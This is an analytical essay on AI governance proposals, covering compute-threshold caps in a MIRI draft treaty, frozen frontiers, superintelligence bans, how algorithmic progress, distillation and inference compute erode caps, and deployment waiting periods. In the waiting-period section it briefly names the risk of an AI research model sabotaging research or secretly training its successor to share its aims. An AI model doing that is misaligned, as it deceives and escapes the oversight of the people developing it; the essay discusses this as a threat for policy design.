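A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. A threshold at 10^24 FLOP is below the training compute of some models that were close to the frontier in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

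MIRI gives several reasons for setting the ceiling so low. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. The frontier models of 2025 already seemed close to some dangerous abilities, and companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models helping novices make biological weapons. The agreement would also take perhaps a year or two to come into force, and training methods would improve in the meantime. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right thing to do is brake.

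It also says that adopting the number would mean "taking a gamble" that 10^24 operations, with the algorithms and data available before the agreement, are not enough to train a superintelligence. The lower threshold adds a second gamble. Nobody would examine runs below 10^22, so the parties would have to hope that even a developer with secretly improved algorithms could not build a superintelligence below that threshold.

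The lower line has a practical basis. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach that line of 10^22 operations, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to cross it by accident. The draft requires any larger cluster to be in a declared and monitored facility, and somebody with sixteen undeclared chips would need about two years to reach the upper line of 10^24. But the choice of sixteen is also a judgment, and according to the notes to the earlier draft, it is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe.

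A low ceiling is also harder to police, because a training run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips is much harder to notice than one of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips. MIRI says it gave this consideration little weight.

Arms-control negotiators have set limits by guesswork before. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests had little scientific basis, but it still prevented larger tests. Setting that limit too high would have allowed somewhat bigger test explosions, whereas if 10^24 is too high and MIRI is right about superintelligence, there may be no chance to correct the figure. MIRI's caution follows from its belief about superintelligence, and a government that doubts that belief will see mostly the drawbacks of caution.

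Exempting existing models avoids most of the losses that the naval powers accepted when they scrapped their battleships. But a company that had trained a very large model before the agreement could keep selling it, while a newcomer could train only up to 10^24 FLOP. Every developer would therefore have a reason to finish its largest training run before the agreement took effect.

### The best AI of a given day

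In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the model OpenAI had released the week before, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, but no leading lab paused.

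An immediate objection was that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published nine days after the letter, answered that most researchers considered training compute a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It also described the demand as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". That turned the dated ceiling into a compute cap whose value only OpenAI knew, because it had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4.

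A dated ceiling still has advantages. People have already lived with the models of that date, so nobody has to predict what 10^24 operations will produce or decide in advance which ability is too dangerous. It also suits people whose worry is something other than superintelligence. MIRI points out that someone who fears losing a job to AI may want no improvement on today's models.

If a treaty froze AI at the level of the best model of 1 January 2027, its drafters would first have to say which model that was. They would have to identify a particular set of weights, because companies keep updating models under the same product name, as OpenAI did with several later versions of GPT-4. Somebody would also have to keep a copy of those weights.

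The dispute over the Soviet SS-25 shows why keeping a copy of the reference model matters. The two governments had no agreed figure for the older missile that the SS-25 was supposed to match. Inspectors in 2030 would have the same trouble if they had only a list of old test scores. With the reference model itself, they could give it any new test and compare the results directly.

The treaty would also have to fix how much computing a model may do while answering a question. Suppose the reference model solves a type of problem in 20 percent of its attempts, and a computer can check the answers. In ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. A new model that succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts is better. But if testers give it only one attempt and the reference model ten, the new model will score 30 percent to the reference model's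 89 percent and pass as legal.

Testers can avoid this by giving both models the same allowance. A harder problem is that the allowance tends to grow. As chips get cheaper, the owner of a permitted model can buy more attempts for the same money, so people can do more with the model even though its weights stay the same. A drafter who wanted to prevent that would have to limit the use of old models as well as the training of new ones.

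Tools raise a similar question. A model that can search the web, run programs and delegate work to copies of itself can do more than the same model in a chat window. The lists of restricted methods in Scher and colleagues' draft leave out techniques that do not change a model's parameters, such as better prompting, so users could keep finding ways to get more from old models. Miotti, by contrast, cites new prompting techniques as a reason to expect that the ceiling will have to be lowered. Under a dated freeze, the parties would have to choose between testing models with the tools of the reference date and testing them with the best tools available at the time of the test. The older tools would make the rule easier to apply, but the best available tools would give a better measure of what a model can do.

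If the rule uses an average test score, a company can offset a large gain in biology with a loss in poetry. A stricter rule might forbid a new model from beating the old one on any test. But scores vary by chance, so a new model of equal ability would beat the old one on about half the tests. The parties would need to allow a margin, like the five percent in SALT II, and companies would probably use all of it. The tests also may not measure ability reliably.

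A ceiling tied to the frontier also has to account for models that a company has trained but not released. If they count towards the frontier, the ceiling may sit at a level the public has never seen, and rivals and foreign governments will need access to a trade secret to know where it is. If they do not count, some companies will own models above the ceiling when it takes effect, and the treaty will have to say whether they must lock them away or delete them. The LessWrong post *AI breakout time*, from September 2026, includes models that companies use only internally, because a model can speed up AI research without going on sale.

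The same post distinguishes two kinds of freeze. One holds each company at its own current level, and the other lets everybody catch up with the leader but go no further. The first resembles the launcher freeze of 1972, which left each side with what it had. Companies and countries that are behind would have the same grievance that Japanese officers had about the naval ratio. The second is fairer to them, but every company except the leader would continue developing AI, and after a few years many more developers would be close to the ceiling.

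### An ability that no AI may have

In March 2026 a draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) to halt the construction of AI data centres quoted the demand about GPT-4 among its findings. It also quoted a later appeal, supported by Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. The later appeal seeks to prohibit a level of ability and names no model or date.

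That September, lawmakers presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

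The first definition may cover more than its sponsors intend. In 2023, the letter's signatories already described AI as becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. A prosecutor could argue that a model which writes software, translates and passes medical exams as well as most people has matched humans across a broad range. A company could answer that the comparison should be with experts, or that "broad" means nearly everything. Who settles that argument matters a lot, because a violation could bring up to twenty years in prison and the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

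Other drafters set a higher bar for "superintelligence". Miotti reserves the word for an AI that exceeds humans in most or all domains, and calls one with human-level performance at a wide variety of tasks "artificial general intelligence". Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity, which is close to the second part of Sanders's definition. Their definition describes exactly what they fear, but no one can test for that ability directly.

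A ceiling set by comparison with people would also move if human capabilities changed. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence could loosen as human capabilities grow.

A limit on ability has an advantage over the alternatives because it still applies when the technology changes. If somebody finds a way to build a dangerous model with a hundredth of the compute, the model is still illegal. A company could also legally build a very large model that only predicts the weather. Both a compute cap and a freeze at a dated frontier need constant adjustment or exceptions to get these cases right.

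### Why drafters who want a capability limit choose compute

Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training.

The best available forecasting tool is the scaling law, a curve that relates a model's prediction error to the compute used in training. Developers fit the curve to small training runs and extend it to estimate a large model's error. MIRI explains why a regulator cannot use this to decide where to put a safety line. The error measures only how well a model predicts text, and nobody has a dependable way to infer from it whether a model could, for example, help design a virus. The curve also assumes that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly. The curve would become more useful under the agreement if the restrictions on research worked.

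A limit on compute requires no such forecast. A thousand H100s that each perform about 10^15 useful operations per second will reach 10^24 operations in a million seconds (just under twelve days). A developer can calculate this before training starts, so it is unlikely to exceed the limit by accident, and an inspector who knows how many chips are running can check the calculation. With a limit on ability, a model may be found to exceed it only after thieves have copied the model's weights or when the model is already impossible to contain.

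The draft by Scher and colleagues combines the two approaches. It defines superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity, but adds that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be trying to build it. An inspector therefore does not have to prove what a model could have done.

Testing models during training would reduce the timing advantage of a compute limit, but not remove it. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the draft already lets officials examine runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP while they are under way. A capability limit could use the same method by requiring a test at each tenth of the run and a stop when the model came near the limit. These tests would catch abilities that develop gradually, but not those that testers failed to bring out or that appeared afterwards, when the developer gave the model further training or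 better tools.

### Too early or too late

Compute only roughly tracks ability, as MIRI acknowledges. A model trained with better data and algorithms can outperform a larger one, and the effect of compute used after the main training run is uncertain. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, calls training compute a workable way to define the frontier but argues that definitions need to be dynamic and focused on capability. Sexton also wants to preserve America's lead over China, which a ceiling at 10^24 would give up. Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the drawbacks of their own plan, along with the loss of beneficial AI and damage to industry and financial markets.

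A ceiling set too low would give up benefits without adding safety. If the dangerous level were 10^28 FLOP, a cap at 10^24 would be ten thousand times lower than necessary. The draft allows exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety testing, but these specific uses would not include a general-purpose assistant that was better at everything and still harmless. MIRI agrees that a ceiling set too low would waste much of what AI could offer.

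A ceiling can also fail by coming too late. The MIRI drafts restrict training and leave existing models in use, which makes sense only if those models are safe. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper that builds on the same plan, still assumes that they are. It argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor inference as well. They would need either to detect forbidden work, such as developing biological weapons, or to verify that chips ran only approved models. They would also have to find and monitor small clusters, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one.

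A month later, *AI breakout time* argued that it was already too late to leave existing models alone. GPT-6 could not yet improve AI entirely on its own, the post said, but it would drastically speed up the work of people trying to build an AI that could. The author's instinct was to destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Even that would only set developers back to the level of the best open-weight models, which the post estimated were six to eight months behind the leaders.

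The post proposes tying the ceiling to breakout time, meaning how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted models to dangerous ones. The precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the post proposes an estimated breakout time of two to three years, in the hope that the true figure is at least one. It rejects tying the ceiling to a fixed amount of compute, the frontier as of a particular date, or the dangerous ability itself. A harmless model may still leave a rogue developer only a short step from a dangerous one, and each step gets shorter because better models speed up the research.

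Tying the ceiling to breakout time makes the permitted level of AI depend on how many chips a developer may own. In the post's example, allowing GPT-6 with a certain maximum number of chips might give the same breakout time as allowing a weaker model, Fable 5.0, with twice as many. Governments could therefore keep a better model by accepting less hardware. But they would have to estimate how long a rogue team would take to do research nobody has done yet, which is at least as hard as guessing how many operations are safe. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, the author would lower the ceiling on AI to keep the breakout time fixed, and would consider ordering the destruction of models that had been legal the day before.

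## How fast does algorithmic progress wear down a fixed compute cap?

A compute cap fixes the number of operations, but developers keep learning to get more out of each one. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *a* every year. After *t* years, a cap of *C* operations buys a model that would have taken this many operations when the parties signed:

C × a^t

To hold capability still, the parties would have to lower the cap to C / a^t.

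*The Closing Window* puts the published estimates of *a* between 3 and 60. The table applies those two values, and 10 as a value in between, to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the figure in the MIRI drafts.

| Yearly factor *a* | What the cap buys after one year | After three years | Cap needed after one year to hold capability still | Years until that cap reaches 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 4.2 |
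| 10 | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^23 | 2 |
| 60 | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^29 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 1.1 |

At *a* = 10, a developer training at a cap of 10^24 could after three years match what would have taken 10^27 at the start, which is the level where Aguirre's much looser plan begins its ban. At *a* = 60, the equivalent would be about two hundred times higher, although nobody knows whether such a rate could last three years.

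The last column matters because nobody would examine runs below 10^22 operations under the MIRI draft. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. It would perform about 10^22 in a year, so a cap lowered to that level would forbid a run that someone could do at home with a single chip from 2020.

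### Where the estimates come from

The estimate of 3 comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models, which Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* summarises. Newer models are usually both larger and better designed, so the researchers had to separate the effects of size and design. They took a scaling law based on model size and the amount of training data, and modified it so that both count for more each year. They then fitted this yearly increase to the 231 models to estimate how much compute better methods save.

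The study covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, where the developer rewards a model for good answers. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Estimates of *a* that include these improvements will therefore be higher, which is one reason the published figures differ so much.

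Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different method to reach a figure of about 3.5. They studied two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same training methods. Within each family, they measured how the length of the tasks a model can complete grows with its training compute, then combined this with a theory of how research progresses.

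Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has heard rumours inside the industry of higher gains, of "10x/year", and guesses at how that figure is calculated. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The company works out that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods are about three times as efficient.

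That calculation overstates the gain from new methods if they work best at large scale. Davidson illustrates this with the mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. It might save 10 percent of the compute in a small run but make a very large run four times as efficient. To remove this effect, the company would test its 2026 methods with 2025's compute. In his example, the gain then shrinks to a factor of 2.5. Davidson thinks companies compare their models often enough for the bias to be small, but a measurement over several years of rapid growth could be much further off. Someone drafting a cap needs the figure for models below the cap, but most published estimates describe an industry whose training runs were growing about fourfold a year.

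The figure can be much lower at small scale, as *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) shows. Patel and Han took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 44 in total, or 1.9 a year.

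This is well below Epoch AI's figure of 3. But Patel and Han could use only methods that companies had made public, and their largest runs were a hundred-thousandth of the MIRI cap. They also argue that work on model design mattered, mainly because it made very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and stopping them from running out of memory. A developer under a cap has no use for that. Better data probably helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. Under a low cap, much of the erosion could therefore come from people selecting better text.

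### What the 2026 figures add

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that developers should compare their models by this measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, analysed the figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

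Loss falls with more training compute as well as with better algorithms, and a graph of loss against time does not separate the two causes, so multiplying *a* by seven would be a mistake. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve partly reflects a backlog, and the rate should drop again once the company has worked through it.

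The data have other weaknesses. All the test text came from OpenAI's own code, and the company acknowledges that there was little of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The article adds that two indexes of overall capability show no matching break, and that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

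The flat part of OpenAI's curve may matter more for a compute cap than the steep part. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss, although the later model can do far more. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. Anthropic's chief science officer also stresses this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which lists reinforcement learning as a separate source of ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

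So for about three years, an estimate of *a* based on OpenAI's pretraining alone would have been close to 1, while capability for a given amount of pretraining rose quickly. A developer under a cap would also look for gains from reinforcement learning, so the cap would have to count the compute spent on it. Even then, the parties could not assume that one year's *a* would hold for the next. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

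Economists who model AI research have the same gap in their data. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* simulates whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress on a fixed stock of chips, and finds that it could in 49 percent of simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty in that result, more than all the model's other parameters together.

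### Does a cap slow the research itself?

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap might reduce *a* as well as limit what developers can build. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this idea on past discoveries. Barnett, who also wrote *The Closing Window*, works at MIRI, which wants restrictions on research as well as on compute.

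He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, or in their direct predecessors. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which is 1/25,000 of the MIRI cap.

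Barnett then estimated that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible if each project could use no more operations than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 in 2019. A limit of eight H100 chips gives a similar result. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across a large cluster, needed hardware equal to about fifty H100s.

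The MIRI draft would let anyone keep sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities, twice Barnett's stricter hardware limit. Its compute cap also applies to each training run separately, while his limit covers all the experiments behind an innovation combined. Without the draft's separate rules on research, many of these innovations would have been legal and hard to notice.

The study could understate or overstate how much compute research needs. It understates the amount by leaving out failed experiments, which papers rarely report, and the compute-intensive testing that a method that works in a small model often needs before a company trusts it in a large one. But scientists who were short of compute would run smaller experiments and drop the unpromising ones sooner, so they would need less than the study suggests. The study also leaves out post-training and the secret methods of closed companies.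 It counts every innovation equally, so if the half that needed the most compute contributed most of the gains, a strict limit would have slowed progress by much more than half.

The compute used to develop algorithmic innovations also grew about 2.5-fold a year among those that needed a significant amount. If that continues, the median innovation in this group will use 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks limits at that level may then slow research.

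Whitfill and his co-authors represent the opposing view, in which progress depends on experiments and experiments depend on compute. Their equation for algorithmic efficiency *A* is:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

*E* is the compute available for experiments, λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how quickly good ideas become harder to find. In the long run, *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If a company's compute grows half as fast, its algorithms also improve half as fast.

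If *E* stops growing, *A* still rises, but its growth rate keeps falling. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that β = 1 and that efficiency was tripling every year when the freeze began. Efficiency would then rise by the same absolute amount each year, reaching 4.3 times its starting level after three years. The cap of 10^24 FLOP would by then be equivalent to 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the starting efficiency, compared with 2.7 × 10^25 if the tripling had continued.

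This result requires a freeze on all the compute used for experiments. A cap on single training runs would still let a company buy more chips and run thousands of smaller experiments. The equation also leaves out researchers, human or artificial, an assumption that Whitfill and colleagues call contestable. Some evidence already counts against the strongest form of that assumption. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that AI has roughly doubled the speed of research by adding labour, without running into a shortage of compute, though he thinks a shortage could still slow research later.

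A cap on training runs would probably lower *a* somewhat, mainly because methods that help only in huge models would lose their value. It would not bring *a* close to 1. To do that, the parties would have to limit the total compute available for experiments, and possibly the number of AI systems working on them.

### More compute at use

A developer can also stay under a training cap and use more compute when the model is run, by letting it make more attempts at a problem or reason for longer.

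*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates the size of the gap with hypothetical figures, in which a capability needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it can compute for longer before answering. If a developer could make that trade, the training compute needed would fall by a factor of 100 on the day the cap took effect, the same reduction as 4.2 years of algorithmic progress at *a* = 3. Ansari finds that the EU's threshold, the revoked American one and the emerging British rules all ignore the compute a model uses to answer.

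Unlike a better algorithm, this method costs money every time it is used. A company with millions of customers might find it too expensive to give each of them a hundred times as much computing. A laboratory that wants one weapon design or one new training method needs far fewer answers and can spend much more on each, so the loophole is widest for the uses that worry drafters most.

Running AI at a given level of capability also gets cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This figure differs from *a* because it measures the price of running AI, not the compute needed to train it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) estimates that the price of AI is falling six times as fast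 as the price of compute, so cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall. Much of the rest comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing. A cap permits the development of small, efficient models, and it would slow this part of the fall only if it also slowed that development.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, or training on another model's output, erodes a cap differently, because the small model benefits from training that someone else did on a larger one. Aguirre's rule of also counting the larger model's training would close this gap in principle. But an inspector would have to know where the training text came from, and a developer could have collected the larger model's answers through thousands of ordinary customer accounts.

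In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. That November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither account gives a number for the formula.

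Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, which limits how far it can erode a worldwide cap. If nobody trains anything above the cap, small models can catch up with the best existing ones, but no better teachers will become available. Some of the fast progress that small models have made in recent years might therefore not continue under a global agreement. If only some countries join, their developers can still distill from models trained elsewhere. The MIRI draft also lets people keep using existing large models, so teachers well above its cap would remain available.

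### Lowering the cap

The parties could reduce the cap each year to match algorithmic progress, but they would have to guess *a*. Suppose they divide the cap by 3 every year and the true factor is 10. After three years, the cap would allow (10/3)^3, or about 37, times as much effective compute as at signing. A developer with a secret improvement would have an incentive to let the parties keep using the lower figure.

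Heim and Koessler, writing about thresholds that trigger regulation, also point out reasons to raise them. Regulators may learn that the models above a threshold pose little risk, or society may get better at defending itself. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also catches more and more small developers, who can least afford the paperwork, and a falling threshold catches even more. Under a cap, those developers would face a ban instead of paperwork.

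Lowering the cap stops working once it reaches the level at which nobody can detect the training. In the MIRI draft that level is 10^22 FLOP, and according to the table, the cap would reach it between 1.1 and 4.2 years after signing. By then, the sixteen unmonitored H100s could complete a dangerous run in about a week, down from about two years at the start. The parties could gain some time by monitoring smaller clusters too, but they would have to inspect many more people.

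### Restricting research

If the parties could slow algorithmic research, they would have to lower the cap less often. At *a* = 1.5, a cap of 10^24 would be equivalent after three years to an initial cap of only 3.4 × 10^24, and a cap lowered to compensate would take more than eleven years to reach 10^22. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

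Barnett suggests officials could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier now, so a government would have trouble recruiting them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a state that keeps foreign inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of its classified laboratories too. If much of the progress comes from choosing better text, as Patel and Han's results suggest, officials would also have to police work that looks like ordinary data cleaning.

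Restrictions on research can also prevent new discoveries, but they cannot withdraw a method that thousands of people have already read. *The Closing Window* classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Restrictions would be even less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves, because officials would learn little from interviewing scientists and would have to monitor what computers were doing.

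### Limiting hardware

Unlike a cap on training, a limit on chips restricts both the total number of experiments and the amount of computing people can use when they run a model. In Whitfill's equation, the limit on experiments is what would slow progress. *The Closing Window* keeps the MIRI draft's rule that larger clusters belong in monitored data centres, and would allow new chips only in those centres. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so tracking new chips looks feasible. Finding the chips that companies have already sold is harder, and governments that expect a ban have a reason to stockpile chips before it starts.

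Better methods of distributed training would weaken the limit by letting many small clusters, each below the threshold, train one model together. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or by asking internet providers to look for the traffic such training produces, though a skilled developer might disguise that traffic. If governments stopped trusting the monitoring equipment, they could as a last resort switch the chips off and let their rivals' inspectors confirm that they were off. Doing so would end the use of even the models that everyone agreed were safe.

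A chip limit would also have to be strict to affect research. Barnett's 2025 study concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already own enough hardware to continue it. A chip limit also wouldn't contain an existing dangerous model, since a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Even if nobody ever built a dangerous model above the cap, enough algorithmic progress could eventually let someone train one on a single consumer graphics card. *The Closing Window* predicts that governing AI through compute would then be infeasible.

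## Which AI proposals let the line move, and how much delay would they buy?

A government that caps compute has to keep lowering the cap to hold AI capability still. Most of the proposals that companies and policy groups made in 2026 are meant to control how fast capability rises, not to stop it from rising. In some, officials decide when to move the limit. In others, the limit rises as time passes, as a company's stock of chips grows, or when developers show that their safeguards are good enough.

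### Legal triggers

Lawmakers provided for revising both the European Union's trigger of 10^25 FLOP and California's of 10^26. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. The Commission can also put a model below the line into the systemic-risk class, and a company can argue that its model above the line does not belong there. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it.

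*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls compute thresholds one of the best options currently available for identifying potentially high-risk models. But a fixed threshold will catch more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 in a conservative scenario and about 80 in an aggressive one.

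Kumar and Manning also tried a trigger that moves automatically, covering any model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. If the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the trigger is at 5 × 10^25. Once somebody completes a run of 3 × 10^27, it rises to 3 × 10^26, and a developer planning a run of 10^26 no longer has any duties. As with the naval escalator clauses, one party can raise the line for the others by building more.

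A relative trigger keeps a regulator's workload steady, but a model trained with 10^26 operations doesn't become safer when somebody else trains a bigger one. The trigger therefore suits a law about the newest models, whose risks nobody has examined yet, much better than a law about one particular danger, such as help with biological weapons. Developers would also have to disclose their largest training runs, or nobody would know where the line was.

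The same definition would not work as a cap, because if no developer may exceed a tenth of the largest training run so far, nobody can set a new record and the line never moves. Drafters who want a cap that rises by itself therefore let companies keep training new models but restrict what they may do with those models.

### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposal for federal law is a cap of this kind. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of later models. He wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models that then do the same. He compares the wait to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

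Anthropic itself has adopted a shorter, 14-day wait. Its staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during that time, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

The AI Futures Project's suggested lag of nine months is much longer. With that lag, the public could probably use a model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one. The group thinks this would help society respond, because people outside the company would see what the model could do before it had influenced its successors. A lag would also delay when an AI working on research could sabotage that research or secretly train the next model to share its own aims.

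A waiting period needs a precise starting point, because developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), the wait begins when the developer files a hash of the model's weights with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone with the weights can compute, and it changes if the weights change. The developer therefore cannot file a weak checkpoint, improve it during the wait and use the improved version when the wait ends, because that version would need its own hash and its own wait.

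The proposal also deals with a company that tries to escape the rule by improving its models in small steps. If the rule applied only to models at least 10 percent more capable than the previous one, a series of 4 percent improvements would never trigger a wait. annawang would instead compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so the third improvement would trigger the rule (1.04³ ≈ 1.12). Models below a separate minimum level of capability would be exempt.

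The wait in this version would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to find. In an emergency, an auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

annawang considered making the company stop training the next checkpoint during the wait as well, but rejected this for two reasons. Developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, since each one would hold up their work. They would also go on discovering better algorithms during the stoppage and could apply them all at once afterwards.

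### Limits that depend on safeguards or people

OpenAI's statement of 30 November would make further progress depend on safety, whereas a waiting period ends whether or not the tests went well. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, would let the limits on superintelligence loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They would set the first threshold according to whether people can still monitor what models do. They do not say where that threshold is, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

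Human abilities change slowly, so for the next few years the limit would rise almost entirely because of better safety methods. It would then work like a licence, staying where it was unless someone could show that their safeguards were sufficient. This answers Downes's complaint that evolving limits are no limits, but only if someone other than the developer judges the evidence.

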